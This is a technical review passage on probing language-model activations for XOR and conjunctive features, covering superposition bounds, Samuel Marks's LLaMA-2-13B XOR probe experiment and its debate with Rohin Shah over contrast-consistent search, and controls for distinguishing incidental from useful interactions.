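*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two ideas that researchers often treat as equivalent. Under *linear representation*, a layer's activations are a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Under *linear accessibility*, a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's value to within a small error. A conjunction can be one of the features, with the interaction term from the previous section as its vector, so linear representation is compatible with a conjunctive representation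 of two contents.

A network can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible, because it can store more features than it has activations. The features' vectors then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly changes the output of the probes for the others. Suppose at most *k* of *m* features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of activations proportional to k·log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) activations, and that k²·log m is enough. If *k* doubles, a nonlinear decoder needs about twice as many activations and a linear one nearly four times as many.

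The square arises because the leaks from all *k* active features may shift a probe's output in the same direction, so each leak has to be less than about 1/*k* of the permitted error. The number of activations needed to keep *m* vectors that close to perpendicular grows with the square of *k*.

They also show that adding a threshold or a ReLU to the linear decoder does not improve the scaling, so a single unit in the next layer has the same limit as a linear probe. This is another reason to prefer linear probes in a test of joint access, since the next layer could pick out in a single step any feature that a linear probe can read.

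Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that the k² result is a worst-case guarantee covering every possible combination of active features. If the features' vectors point in random directions, the leaks for any particular combination tend to cancel, and a number of activations proportional to k·log m is enough with high probability. A linear probe would then find most stored features most of the time but fail on unlucky combinations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term *linear superposition* when a linear decoder can recover the features in superposition and *non-linear superposition* when they need a nonlinear one. Vompa adds that transformers can decode nonlinearly, so a language model could use features that a linear probe misses.

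When a linear probe fails on XOR, then, the network may have no conjunctive code, or it may have one that other features obscure. Success with a quadratic probe can't distinguish these cases, because that probe would succeed in both as long as it could read the two contents separately. Its failure would be more informative, but only if it had enough training data. The largest Pythia model that Lee and Kondor tested has 1,024 activations per token, which can form more than half a million distinct products. Even when they reduced each word pair to 60 scores, a probe that could use every product fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new pairs. In the agreement test, it scored about 0.08 lower on those pairs than the probe with only one product of weighted sums.

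Some networks apparently do the multiplying themselves. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that a network represents a sentence such as "the actor will see the chef" by multiplying the vector for each word by a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and adding up the products. Adding the word vectors alone would give the same result if the chef saw the actor. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in three large language models' activations at the full stop, and more than 90% in models trained to represent whole texts. Linear probes derived from the formula identified the subject, verb and object about as well as conventionally trained probes.

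If the formula is right, the network binds each word to its role, and a linear probe can read the result at a single position. But the products for different roles are added together, so the subject's contribution doesn't depend on the object. A linear probe for the XOR of "the subject is the actor" and "the object is the chef" could not exceed 75% accuracy on activations that fit the formula exactly. The variation that the formula leaves unexplained in the language models could include an interaction between subject and object, but the fit alone doesn't show whether it does.

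### Which layer and which position

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset. They also separate whether a network *forms* a representation from whether it *uses* it, and probing gives evidence only about whether the network forms it. Across the studies they cover, linear probes tend to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this.

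There are additional reasons to probe the middle layers for conjunctions. At the start of a language model, each position holds information only about its own token, so attention has to bring the two contents together before they can be combined. Final-layer activations at a position are used only to predict the next token, so a conjunction that first appeared there could influence that prediction, but no later layer could use it for reasoning. An experimenter who tries every layer should also choose the best one on data separate from the data used to report its score, since the highest of, say, forty scores will be inflated by luck.

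A linear probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of feature, as in an example from the survey by Lee and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers, but probes for whether it was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate. The colour results alone might have suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. A stone's colour is the XOR of two other facts, whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is white. We would expect linear probes for colour to do poorly if the model coded those facts separately and additively. A quadratic probe could have multiplied the two codes and made it look as if the model represented colour as well.

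Position matters because the activations at each token in a language model can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "Alice has a red cup", the activations at "cup" can depend on both the owner and the colour, but those at "Alice" can't depend on the colour. If an experimenter joins the activations from "Alice" to those from "red", the combined vector may contain both contents even if the model never brings them to the same place, as with the two unconnected networks. A linear probe still can't combine the contents into a conjunction itself, because it only adds what it finds at one position to what it finds at the other. This is also true if the experimenter averages the positions first. With a nonlinear probe, reading a single position is better, because finding both contents there shows that the model has at least moved them to the same place. Because the model moves information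 between tokens, the binding information at one token can increase from layer to layer, even though the total across all tokens can't.

A probe that reads only one position, such as the last token of the sentence, may miss joint access that the model has. The model may store the two contents at separate tokens and use attention to retrieve them together only when a question requires both.

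## A worked run: arbitrary XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

In January 2024 Samuel Marks, who studies the internals of language models, ran the best-known XOR experiment on one. He trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B for XORs that the model had no evident reason to compute. He expected the probes to fail, which he wanted to use as evidence that the XORs were not there, but they were almost perfectly accurate.

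### The dispute over unsupervised truth probes

Marks was arguing with Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for finding how a model represents truth without labels for which statements are true. For each film review, the experimenter writes two texts, one ending by calling the review "positive" and the other by calling it "negative". The method then trains a linear probe to give confident, opposite answers to the two texts. Researchers hope that few features besides the model's representation of truth fit this pattern. Before training, the experimenter subtracts the average activations of the "positive" texts from those of each "positive" text, and does the same for the "negative" texts, to keep the probe from simply detecting the final word.

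Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that CCS often finds something other than knowledge. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of texts and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

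A probe that does this has to compute an XOR. It must give opposite outputs for the two texts about each review, so if it outputs yes for "positive" with "Banana", it must output no for "negative" with "Banana", and the reverse for "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues proved that such a probe achieves the best possible score on the method's training objective, whatever yes-or-no feature replaces "Banana". The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute the XOR from a real model's activations. Marks doubted that one could, because the subtraction should have removed the linear code for "positive" and "negative".

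Shah replied that the subtraction leaves a separate direction for the XOR intact, and that language models do have such directions. A model with linear codes for *a*, *b* and their XOR can read any Boolean function of *a* and *b* linearly, which might be useful to later layers. He guessed that XOR directions were common, but did not claim that every pair of features has one.

Marks tested the stronger claim that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR. He called this "representation of arbitrary XORs". He counted a feature as linearly represented if an accurate linear probe for it exists, though he noted that he would normally also require the model to use the probe's direction. His experiment therefore tested for conjunctive representations but did not determine whether the model had joint access.

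### The experiment

The sentences came from two datasets that Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote for *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent truth. One contains true and false statements about which country a city is in, and the other contains the same statements with "not" inserted. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports 1,496 statements in the first set, so the two together have 2,992.

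Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then tracked three features: has_alice, has_not and label (whether the statement is true). Two invented pairs show how they combine:

| Statement | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice XOR has_not | has_not XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Oslo is in Norway. | yes | no | true | yes | yes |
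| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Norway. | yes | yes | false | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Turin is in Mexico. | no | no | false | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Turin is not in Mexico. | no | yes | true | yes | no |

Crossing has_alice with has_not gives four cells of about 748 statements each. Marks chose this pair because its XOR has no natural meaning, and he could think of nothing the model would use it for.

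Marks saved the residual stream vector from layer 14 at the final full stop of each statement. He trained linear probes by logistic regression on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. He chose the layer and position based on the earlier work, in which he and Tegmark had swapped activations between runs and found that those at the end of a statement affected whether the model called it true. He therefore did not search the layers for the one with the best XOR score.

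Every statement ends with the same full stop, so the model must have moved any information about the speaker or "not" to that position. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared truth probes with and without a final full stop. Without it, a probe on the last word ranked true statements above false ones 53.4% of the time, averaged over six models, at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. With it, the probe did so 50% of the time.

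The XOR probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate on the test statements. This included the probe for has_alice XOR has_not.

Marks then subtracted the average activations of the negated statements from the activations of each negated statement, did the same for the statements without "not", and repeated the experiment. CCS uses the same kind of subtraction. The subtraction makes has_not unreadable to a linear probe, but probes could still read has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label with good accuracy.

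This version is a stricter test than the first. As before, let *u* be what Alice adds to the activations when there is no "not", and let *I* be the interaction term. After the subtraction, the average activations in the four cells are:

- Bob, no "not": −u/2
- Alice, no "not": +u/2
- Bob, "not": −(u + I)/2
- Alice, "not": +(u + I)/2

If the layer is additive, *I* is zero and Bob's two cells have the same average, as do Alice's two. The XOR label differs within each pair, so a linear probe cannot exceed 50% accuracy, whereas it could reach 75% without the subtraction. If *I* is large enough to turn *u* + *I* away from *u*, a probe can give *u* a positive total and *u* + *I* a negative one, and so read the XOR.

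The result also held in two variants. In one, Marks put the name at the end of the statement and read the activations at the name. In the other, he replaced the statements with random text generated by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Linear probes could read the XOR of the two added words almost perfectly.

The XOR contributed little to the activations. Marks saw this by looking at the activations' *principal components*, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first component roughly tracked has_not and the third tracked has_alice, but the XOR of the two began to appear only around the sixth. A probe can still read such a weak signal accurately if there is little noise in the same direction.

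As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays, which erased what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not from the shuffled network, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. So the XOR was readable in the original model because of something the model had learned, not just because of its size and design.

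### How good a test it was

Each of LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream vectors has 5,120 activations, and there were only about 2,400 training statements. With more activations than statements, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of the training set, including a random one. Only accuracy on the roughly 600 test statements is therefore informative. If a probe's true accuracy were 75%, its score on 600 statements would typically vary by only about two percentage points, so luck cannot explain a score near 100%.

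The design also limits a probe on an additive layer to 75% accuracy, even though each city appears with only one speaker. In such a layer, inserting "not" changes the probe's total by the same amount in every statement. To get the XOR right, the probe would need that change to flip its answer from yes to no for Alice's statements and from no to yes for Bob's. A fixed change cannot do both, so the probe gets at most half of one speaker's statements right.

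The train/test split is the weakest part of the design. Marks took 80% of each dataset for training and apparently did not keep each statement together with its negation. If he sampled the two sets independently, about four in five test statements had their negation in the training set. A statement and its negation share a speaker, a city and a country, but have opposite values of has_alice XOR has_not. A probe that has partly memorised the training statement will therefore lean towards the same, wrong answer for its negation. For this XOR, the split lowers the test score, which makes the near-perfect result stronger evidence.

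The bias goes the other way for has_not XOR label. Both members of a pair have the same value, because this XOR records whether the city is in the named country. Memorising one member helps the probe classify the other, so leakage could account for part of that probe's score.

A similar downward bias appeared in the shuffled network, where the probe for label scored well below 50%. This puzzled several readers. Marks suggested that the random split caused the low score, with a word like "India" misleading the probe as "teapot" did in the earlier example, and one of the readers agreed. Marks later ran a version with 10,000 random texts, mainly to check that such low scores would not recur with more data.

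Memorisation would also have lowered the XOR score in the shuffled network, so a weak XOR code there might have gone unnoticed. The control rules out a code as easy to read as the trained model's, but perhaps not a weaker one.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by splitting the data differently. Vicidomini never divides a pair between training and test sets, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a split that keeps each statement with its negation.

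The evidence is also too narrow to support the word "arbitrary". Marks tested a handful of pairs in one trained model, using mostly short templated sentences. In has_alice XOR has_not, a single conspicuous word determines whether each feature is present. One reader predicted that prominent features like these would be combined with many others, while less prominent ones would not.

Two early attempts by others had mixed results. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the speaker and the review's sentiment. Probes for the speaker and the sentiment separately were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and did not exceed 75%. The researcher had low confidence in this result, which is hard to interpret. If sentiment is readable with exactly 90% accuracy, a probe on an additive layer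 could reach only about 70% on the XOR, so 75% could reflect a weak interaction, but if sentiment is readable almost perfectly, an additive code could explain the whole score.

The other attempt used Pythia-70m, which has less than a hundredth of LLaMA-2-13B's parameters. The XOR score passed 75% only at training step 16,000 and only at the last layer, so no later layer could use the conjunction.

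### Why readable XORs should stop probes from generalising

Marks found his result hard to reconcile with the fact that linear probes often work on data unlike their training data. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for *a* using only inputs where *b* is false. On these inputs, *a* and *a* XOR *b* have the same value, so the training labels fit both equally well. On inputs where *b* is true, the two have opposite values.

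He illustrated the problem with a cube whose three perpendicular edges represent *a*, *b* and their XOR. The four cells lie at four corners, no two joined by an edge. The two training cells are at opposite corners of one face, and logistic regression would learn the diagonal between them, which weights *a* and XOR equally. Both test cells have the same position along that diagonal, so the probe cannot separate them.

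The argument assumes that the activations vary as much along the XOR edge as along the edge for *a*. Let *s* be the length of the XOR edge when the edge for *a* has length 1. The probe's total is then a + s²·(a XOR b), with the threshold halfway between the totals for the two training cells:

| a | b | Used for | Total if s = 1 | Total if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | training | 0 | 0 |
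| 1 | 0 | training | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | testing | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | testing | 1 | 1 |
| | | **threshold** | 1 | 0.625 |

When *s* is 1, both test cells fall exactly on the threshold and accuracy is 50%, as Marks argued. When *s* is 0.5, the probe still learns a mixture of *a* and the XOR, but it classifies both test cells correctly.

Shah gave this as one of his replies, because he expected basic features to be more prominent in the activations than XORs derived from them. The code for *a* would then outweigh the reversed XOR, and the probe would only be somewhat less confident. He also suggested that a probe might learn a direction closer to pure *a* than the diagonal. Marks agreed that a shorter XOR edge would reduce the problem, but not that it would remove it. In the table, the gap between the two totals falls from 1.25 in training to 0.75 in testing, so noise will cause more errors.

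Marks's own data fit this account. A probe for label trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. The XOR of speaker and truth therefore seems to have had a short edge, and the XOR of negation and truth a longer one. A probe can generalise even when the XOR is readable, because the XOR's edge can be long enough compared with the noise to be read, yet short enough compared with the edge for *a* to let the probe generalise.

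Newgas gives a related answer. In his small network for computing ANDs, a probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read *a*. Experimenters usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe, so a probe that could use either feature will tend to favour *a*.

Shah also doubted that the problem was new, because a feature that never varies in training can already mislead a learner. For example, a game-playing agent trained only in levels with monsters may keep collecting shields in levels without monsters. Marks replied that this agent had learned from an ordinary correlation between shields and high scores, which an experimenter can break by changing the training data. But if every XOR is readable, the training data would have to vary every feature that the model represents, even those unrelated to *a*. Shah still saw the XOR case as a correlation in the training data, between *a*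 and the XOR.

Marks's second worry was that XORs can themselves be combined. Three features have four XORs (three of pairs and one of all three), and twenty features have more than a million. A model that made all of them readable would contain far more features than anyone had supposed. Shah thought it more likely that models represent many XORs of two features but few of three or more.

One reader used a theorem of Forster's to prove that the strongest version of the claim is impossible. Making the XOR of every subset of *N* features linearly readable, for every combination of the features' values, takes at least about 2^(N/2) activations. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations, so it could do this for at most 24 features. The bound doesn't rule out a model that represents the XOR of every pair of features, since there are far fewer pairs than subsets.

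### Truth and negation in later models

Later studies provide more evidence about has_not XOR label than about has_alice XOR has_not. Vicidomini wrote facts in four forms (true or false, with or without "not") and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to statements without "not" ranked a true statement above a false one 98.1% of the time when neither was negated, but only 7.9% when both were. An additive layer would not produce this reversal, because adding "not" would move true and false statements by the same amount and keep their order.

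Vicidomini also compared the direction from false to true in affirmative statements with the same direction in negated ones. In an additive layer the two would be identical, with a cosine of 1, but the cosine was −0.415. The difference between them is the interaction term, up to sign. If they are equally long, the cosine is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which makes *s* about 1.6. A reversal requires *s* to be greater than 1. When he ranked negated statements along the average of the two directions, which cancels the interaction, the ranking was correct 95.4% of the time.

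In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four newer models using the same city statements as Marks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements without "not" classified negated statements almost entirely backwards in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well to them in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the one that does not reverse explained about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the reversing direction then faded. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for plain and negated statements are opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

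These results confirm a strong interaction between truth and negation, but has_not XOR label is also a single fact, namely whether the city is in the named country. If early layers represent this fact and "not" separately, then truth is the XOR that the model then computes, and the result is obviously useful to it. Marks's main experiment probed for has_alice XOR has_not only at layer 14, so it doesn't show where in the network that XOR appears or whether it fades in later layers.

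## Checking whether the mixing is incidental

Linear probes read has_alice XOR has_not from LLaMA-2-13B almost perfectly, although Marks could think of no use the model would have for it. He may have missed one, or the interaction term may be a side effect of other computation. Such side effects can arise in at least four ways, and several controls help distinguish them from a code the model learned for a purpose.

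### Random units already mix their inputs

Suppose a layer codes two contents additively, with equal strength and an average of zero, and the next layer consists of many ReLU units with random weights. Even without training, the effect of one content on such a unit depends on the other content. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the similarity between such a layer's responses to two inputs when the layer is very wide. Here it implies that the variance along the XOR direction is 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the variance along the direction for either content.

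The share falls as more contents vary at once. With *k* equally strong contents, the formula gives each pair's XOR roughly 0.64/k of the variance of a single content, or about 3% for twenty contents and 0.6% for a hundred. The interactions of all the other pairs also add noise. A thousand contents form about half a million pairs, far more than a layer of a thousand units can represent separately.

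Fabien Roger saw this dependence in a quick experiment he ran in response to Marks's results. He passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. The XOR of two entries was linearly readable when he built the input from many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every entry was a separate feature. Copying leaves few distinct features and many units to combine them. Roger noted that features in transformers are often redundant, though perhaps not enough to explain Marks's results.

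Neuroscientists have studied random mixing for longer. Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, simulated 1,000 units with fixed random connections and trained only the connections to the output units. The task, designed for monkeys, was to find which of four targets gave a reward and then keep choosing it. In 99.9% of the units, the effect of the chosen target depended on whether the network was still searching. The same was true of 32.9% of the 85 neurons they analysed from a frontal region of monkeys' brains. The simulated figure is higher partly because the simulation had no noise, so even a tiny interaction could reach statistical significance. With moderate noise added to the inputs, the figure fell to 74%.

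One conjunction in this task is clearly useful, because the first reward after a search means it is time to stop exploring. Only about 1% of the simulated units responded most strongly to that event, no more than chance would produce. Even so, Enel and colleagues successfully trained an output unit to detect it in all 30 of their simulated networks. A consumer can therefore learn to read a conjunction that arose by accident, so an accidental origin doesn't show that the system lacks joint access.

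### Interference between features

A trained network might produce XORs as a by-product of other computations. Hoagy Cunningham, an interpretability researcher, suggested that the model computes each of two features slightly differently when the other is present. For example, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so any attention it gives to "not" leaves less for the speaker's name.

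Suppose two heads copy information about the speaker to the final full stop. Changing Bob to Alice changes the name's vector by *p* in the first head and by *q* in the second. Without "not", each head puts an attention weight of 0.5 on the name, so the change adds 0.5p + 0.5q at the full stop. With "not", the first head's weight on the name falls to 0.4, and the change adds 0.4p + 0.5q. The interaction term is the difference, −0.1p. A linear probe can use it because *p* and *q* point in different directions. With only the first head, the interaction would lie along the speaker direction, and the probe could not read the XOR.

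Cunningham expected similar effects in neurons that help to compute both features. If this hypothesis is right, the two codes for the speaker are nearly the same, so the XOR should account for little of the variance, as it did in Marks's data. Cunningham acknowledged that this is weak evidence, since an XOR that the model had learned to compute would probably also be less prominent than the basic features. A better test would be to train a small network on a known set of features, in a task that doesn't require their XORs, or to write its weights by hand, and check whether probes can still find the XORs.

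### Many features that each carry a little of the conjunction

Marks thought a different explanation was most likely, though he found it somewhat surprising too. A model may have many features that are useful for other purposes and happen to respond to the combination of *a* and *b* slightly more than the separate effects of *a* and *b* predict. A feature for Michael Jordan is an extreme case, since it is close to the conjunction of a first name and a last name. No single feature is likely to come this close to the conjunction of "Alice" and "not", but a probe can add up weak signals from many features. If 900 features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation when both contents are true, and their noise is independent, their sum shifts by three of its own standard deviations.

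An experimenter can test this by removing the related features and probing again. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, did something similar for arithmetic in three language models. They looked for geometric shapes, such as a helix, in the activations for each quantity in a calculation, then removed the directions that coded a list of related quantities. If the evidence for a shape did not rise after the removal, they classified the shape as inherited from those quantities. Of the 1,330 cases, 81% met this criterion. In 23 × 17, for instance, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so a probe for that digit may be detecting the smaller product.

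If an XOR disappears when the experimenter removes features that correlate with it, the mixing is more likely to be incidental. If the XOR remains, it may have its own code, or the experimenter may have missed some correlated features. For an arbitrary pair like has_alice and has_not, it is hard to know which features to remove.

### Computation in superposition

A network may also compute many conjunctions at once because doing so takes fewer resources than selecting a few. In the *Universal-AND problem*, a layer receives *m* inputs, each on or off, with only a few on at a time, and a linear readout must be able to recover the AND of every pair. One neuron per pair would be enough, but 100 inputs would need 4,950 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses fewer. Each neuron reads a random subset of the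 inputs and checks whether at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives an approximate AND for that pair. The number of neurons needed grows as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable layers with random weights make every pairwise AND readable. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the layer's width. If a probe can read *a*, *b* and their AND, it can also read their XOR.

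The small network in Newgas's *Compressed Computation* shows how this works. Training gave each unit a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25 on each input. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes. This table gives each class's typical output, ignoring other inputs and assuming a bias of 0.05:

| First input, second input | A: 0.1 on both | B1: 0.1 on first only | B2: 0.1 on second only | C: −0.25 on both |
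|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three weighted sums of these outputs recover three different labels:

- AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- first input = 4A + 2.7B1 − 4B2 − 2.7C
- XOR = 6.7B1 + 6.7B2 − 13.3C

Newgas trained the network only for AND, but the four classes respond differently enough that the other two sums also work. The largest XOR weight falls on class C, which contains only about 6% of the units. If every unit is equally noisy, the XOR readout has about 3.5 times the noise of the readout for one input.

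Training the first layer turned out to be largely unnecessary. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. He suggests that any sparse features stored in sufficiently random directions allow an approximate linear readout of any Boolean function. But when the inputs were less sparse, with ten or more of the 100 on together, training began to favour cruder solutions, including one that just adds the two inputs.

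### The case that the XORs are useful

Shah pointed out that it is hard to know what helps a model predict the next token. "Not" changes the meaning of whatever it applies to, so a model might benefit from routinely combining it with other features. Another participant in the discussion suggested a broader use. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will need, so they might compute many, and later layers would select the useful ones. If so, XORs without a clear use should fade as the model gets close to perfect prediction, and deleting them should make the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. No one in the discussion tested either prediction.

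Marks replied that some of the XORs he found, such as whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" appears, have no evident use. To explain these by their utility, one would have to suppose that the model learned a general habit of computing XORs. Shah expected both explanations to be partly right, with the useful XORs strongly represented and most of the others incidental.

Random layers and computation in superposition both make some XORs readable as a side effect, so finding one is only weak evidence for the utility explanation. An XOR that is larger or more consistent than these mechanisms would produce would be stronger evidence, and most of the following controls are meant to measure whether it is.

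### Untrained and shuffled networks

If probes can read an XOR as well from an untrained network as from the trained one, either random mixing is enough to explain the result or simpler features of the inputs predict the XOR. Shi and colleagues give an example from chess, where the right to castle depends on several facts, including whether the king and the rook have moved. Probes on a randomly initialised network scored 0.89 for castling rights, because these rights correlate with the move number and with the syntax of the game's transcript.

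Marks's shuffled LLaMA gave the opposite result, with no XOR score above 75%. This counts against random expansion alone, but not against the other routes, in which mixing is a side effect of learned features. One of Marks's readers similarly objected that a random network would not be expected to form the general-purpose representations that a trained one does. The comparison is also fair only if probes can read *a* and *b* separately from both networks, because a network that loses either one will lose their XOR too.

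### Random labels and splits by item

A control task tests whether the probe could have learned the labels by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural network probes at identifying parts of speech, but more selective.

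Later researchers questioned the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is quite unlike a real linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

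Experimenters can also shuffle the real labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control for parity, the XOR of many bits. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. The shuffling can also preserve a suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations would lead to success, but success was more common at some token positions than at others. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only within each position, and all 50 real probes still outperformed their controls. For has_alice XOR has_not, experimenters could similarly shuffle labels within each speaker's statements.

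*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This is reasonable, but an incidental interaction is also present in the activations, so it can produce high selectivity too. High selectivity therefore shows that there is an XOR to explain, but it isn't evidence for or against the XOR being incidental.

Splitting the data by item is more informative if the test items also differ in kind from the training items. If a probe trained on some cities falls to 75% on new ones, the interaction was specific to the training cities. If it works on new cities but fails on film reviews, its direction probably depends on what else is in the text, as we would expect if that direction is a sum of many correlated features. A later layer has fixed weights, so a code it uses should keep roughly the same direction in different texts. An XOR that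 transfers widely therefore gives some support to the utility explanation, though two features might also interfere in the same way wherever they occur.

### Three-way XORs

Adding a third content, such as whether the city is in Europe, gives eight cells. The 75% ceiling no longer applies, because a layer might have interactions between each pair of contents but none among all three. In such a layer, a linear probe's totals for the four cells where the three-way XOR is true have the same sum as its totals for the other four. The probe must therefore get at least one cell wrong, so the ceiling is 87.5%.

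Incidental interactions should weaken quickly as the number of contents grows. In Newgas's network, three inputs divide the units into eight classes, which makes three-way combinations readable but with much larger errors. In the random network that Enel and colleagues simulated, 74% of units still had an interaction between target and phase under moderate noise, but only 15% had a three-way interaction that also involved time within the trial.

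Shah pointed out that the utility explanation also predicts few three-way XORs, because they are less useful, so their absence does little to distinguish the two explanations. It is some evidence against a general tendency to compute XORs, since, as Marks noted, the model would need some way to avoid combining the resulting XORs with further features. A three-way XOR of arbitrary contents that was as strong as the two-way ones would be hard to explain as a side effect.

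### How strong the interaction is

Yang and colleagues measure the strength of an XOR by dividing the variance along its direction by the variance along the direction for *a*. This ratio, ν, is the *s*² of Marks's cube, so the directions for *a* when *b* is false and when *b* is true have a cosine of (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers with random units, ReLU and some similar nonlinearities can shrink this cosine but cannot change its sign. One such layer can therefore give an additive code a ν of at most 1. A small ν is consistent with random mixing or interference, but a ν well above 1 needs another explanation. Vicidomini's result for truth and negation implies a ν of about 2.4, likely because the XOR is a single stored fact.

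Removing a nonlinearity can show where some of the mixing comes from. Yang and colleagues tried this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. For each of 18 pairs of languages, they measured how consistent the direction from one language to the other was across 80 word pairs. Replacing the nonlinear step in the last feed-forward block with a linear one raised the average cosine from 0.207 to 0.242, so that step caused some of the inconsistency, but most of it came from elsewhere. In an XOR experiment, a drop in ν after the same replacement would show that the block had contributed to the interaction.

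### Generalisation across conditions

An experimenter can also gauge the interaction by training a probe for *a* only where *b* is false and testing it only where *b* is true. Neuroscientists call the resulting accuracy *cross-condition generalisation performance*, which Bernardi and colleagues used in 2020 to study the geometry of abstraction in monkeys' brains. Yang and colleagues show that this accuracy depends on the same cosine. Suppose the two values of *a* are four standard deviations apart in the test condition, and the experimenter adjusts the threshold for that condition. The expected error is then about 2% for an additive code and 50% if the cosine is zero. For two contents passed through the random ReLU layer described earlier, the cosine is 0.47 and the error is about 17%.

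We would expect incidental mixing to produce a readable XOR alongside good generalisation, although a model could still use a weak signal. Poor generalisation suggests a stronger interaction, which is harder to dismiss as a side effect.

A system can show a very strong interaction without computing the combination for its own sake. Yang and colleagues analysed recordings from macaques that saw boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. In V4, an intermediate visual area, probes for limbs were 37% accurate when tested on a kind of object they were not trained on, and probes for naturalness were 39% accurate. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the XOR outweighed the contents. In IT, a later visual area, the figures were 60% and 66%. The XOR groups boats with animals and tables with fruits, and V4 seems unlikely to compute this grouping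 for its own sake. Some simpler visual property probably separates the two groups, much as a city's location can account for the XOR of truth and negation.

### Why passing every control does not show use

All these controls concern the activations at one layer and how they came about. They would give the same results at layer 14 whether or not later layers used the XOR.

The arithmetic experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. Of the cases they tested, 89% were decodable before any preprocessing. They also changed the activations to test whether the model's answers depended on the shapes they had found. Shapes that survived the removal of related quantities affected the answers about as often as shapes inherited from those quantities. Knowing whether a shape belonged to the quantity being probed therefore told them little about whether the model relied on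 that shape.

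## Testing whether the model uses the conjunction

The controls above can show that a layer has an interaction term and suggest where it came from. To find out whether any later part of the network uses that term, an experimenter has to change it and see what happens to the output.

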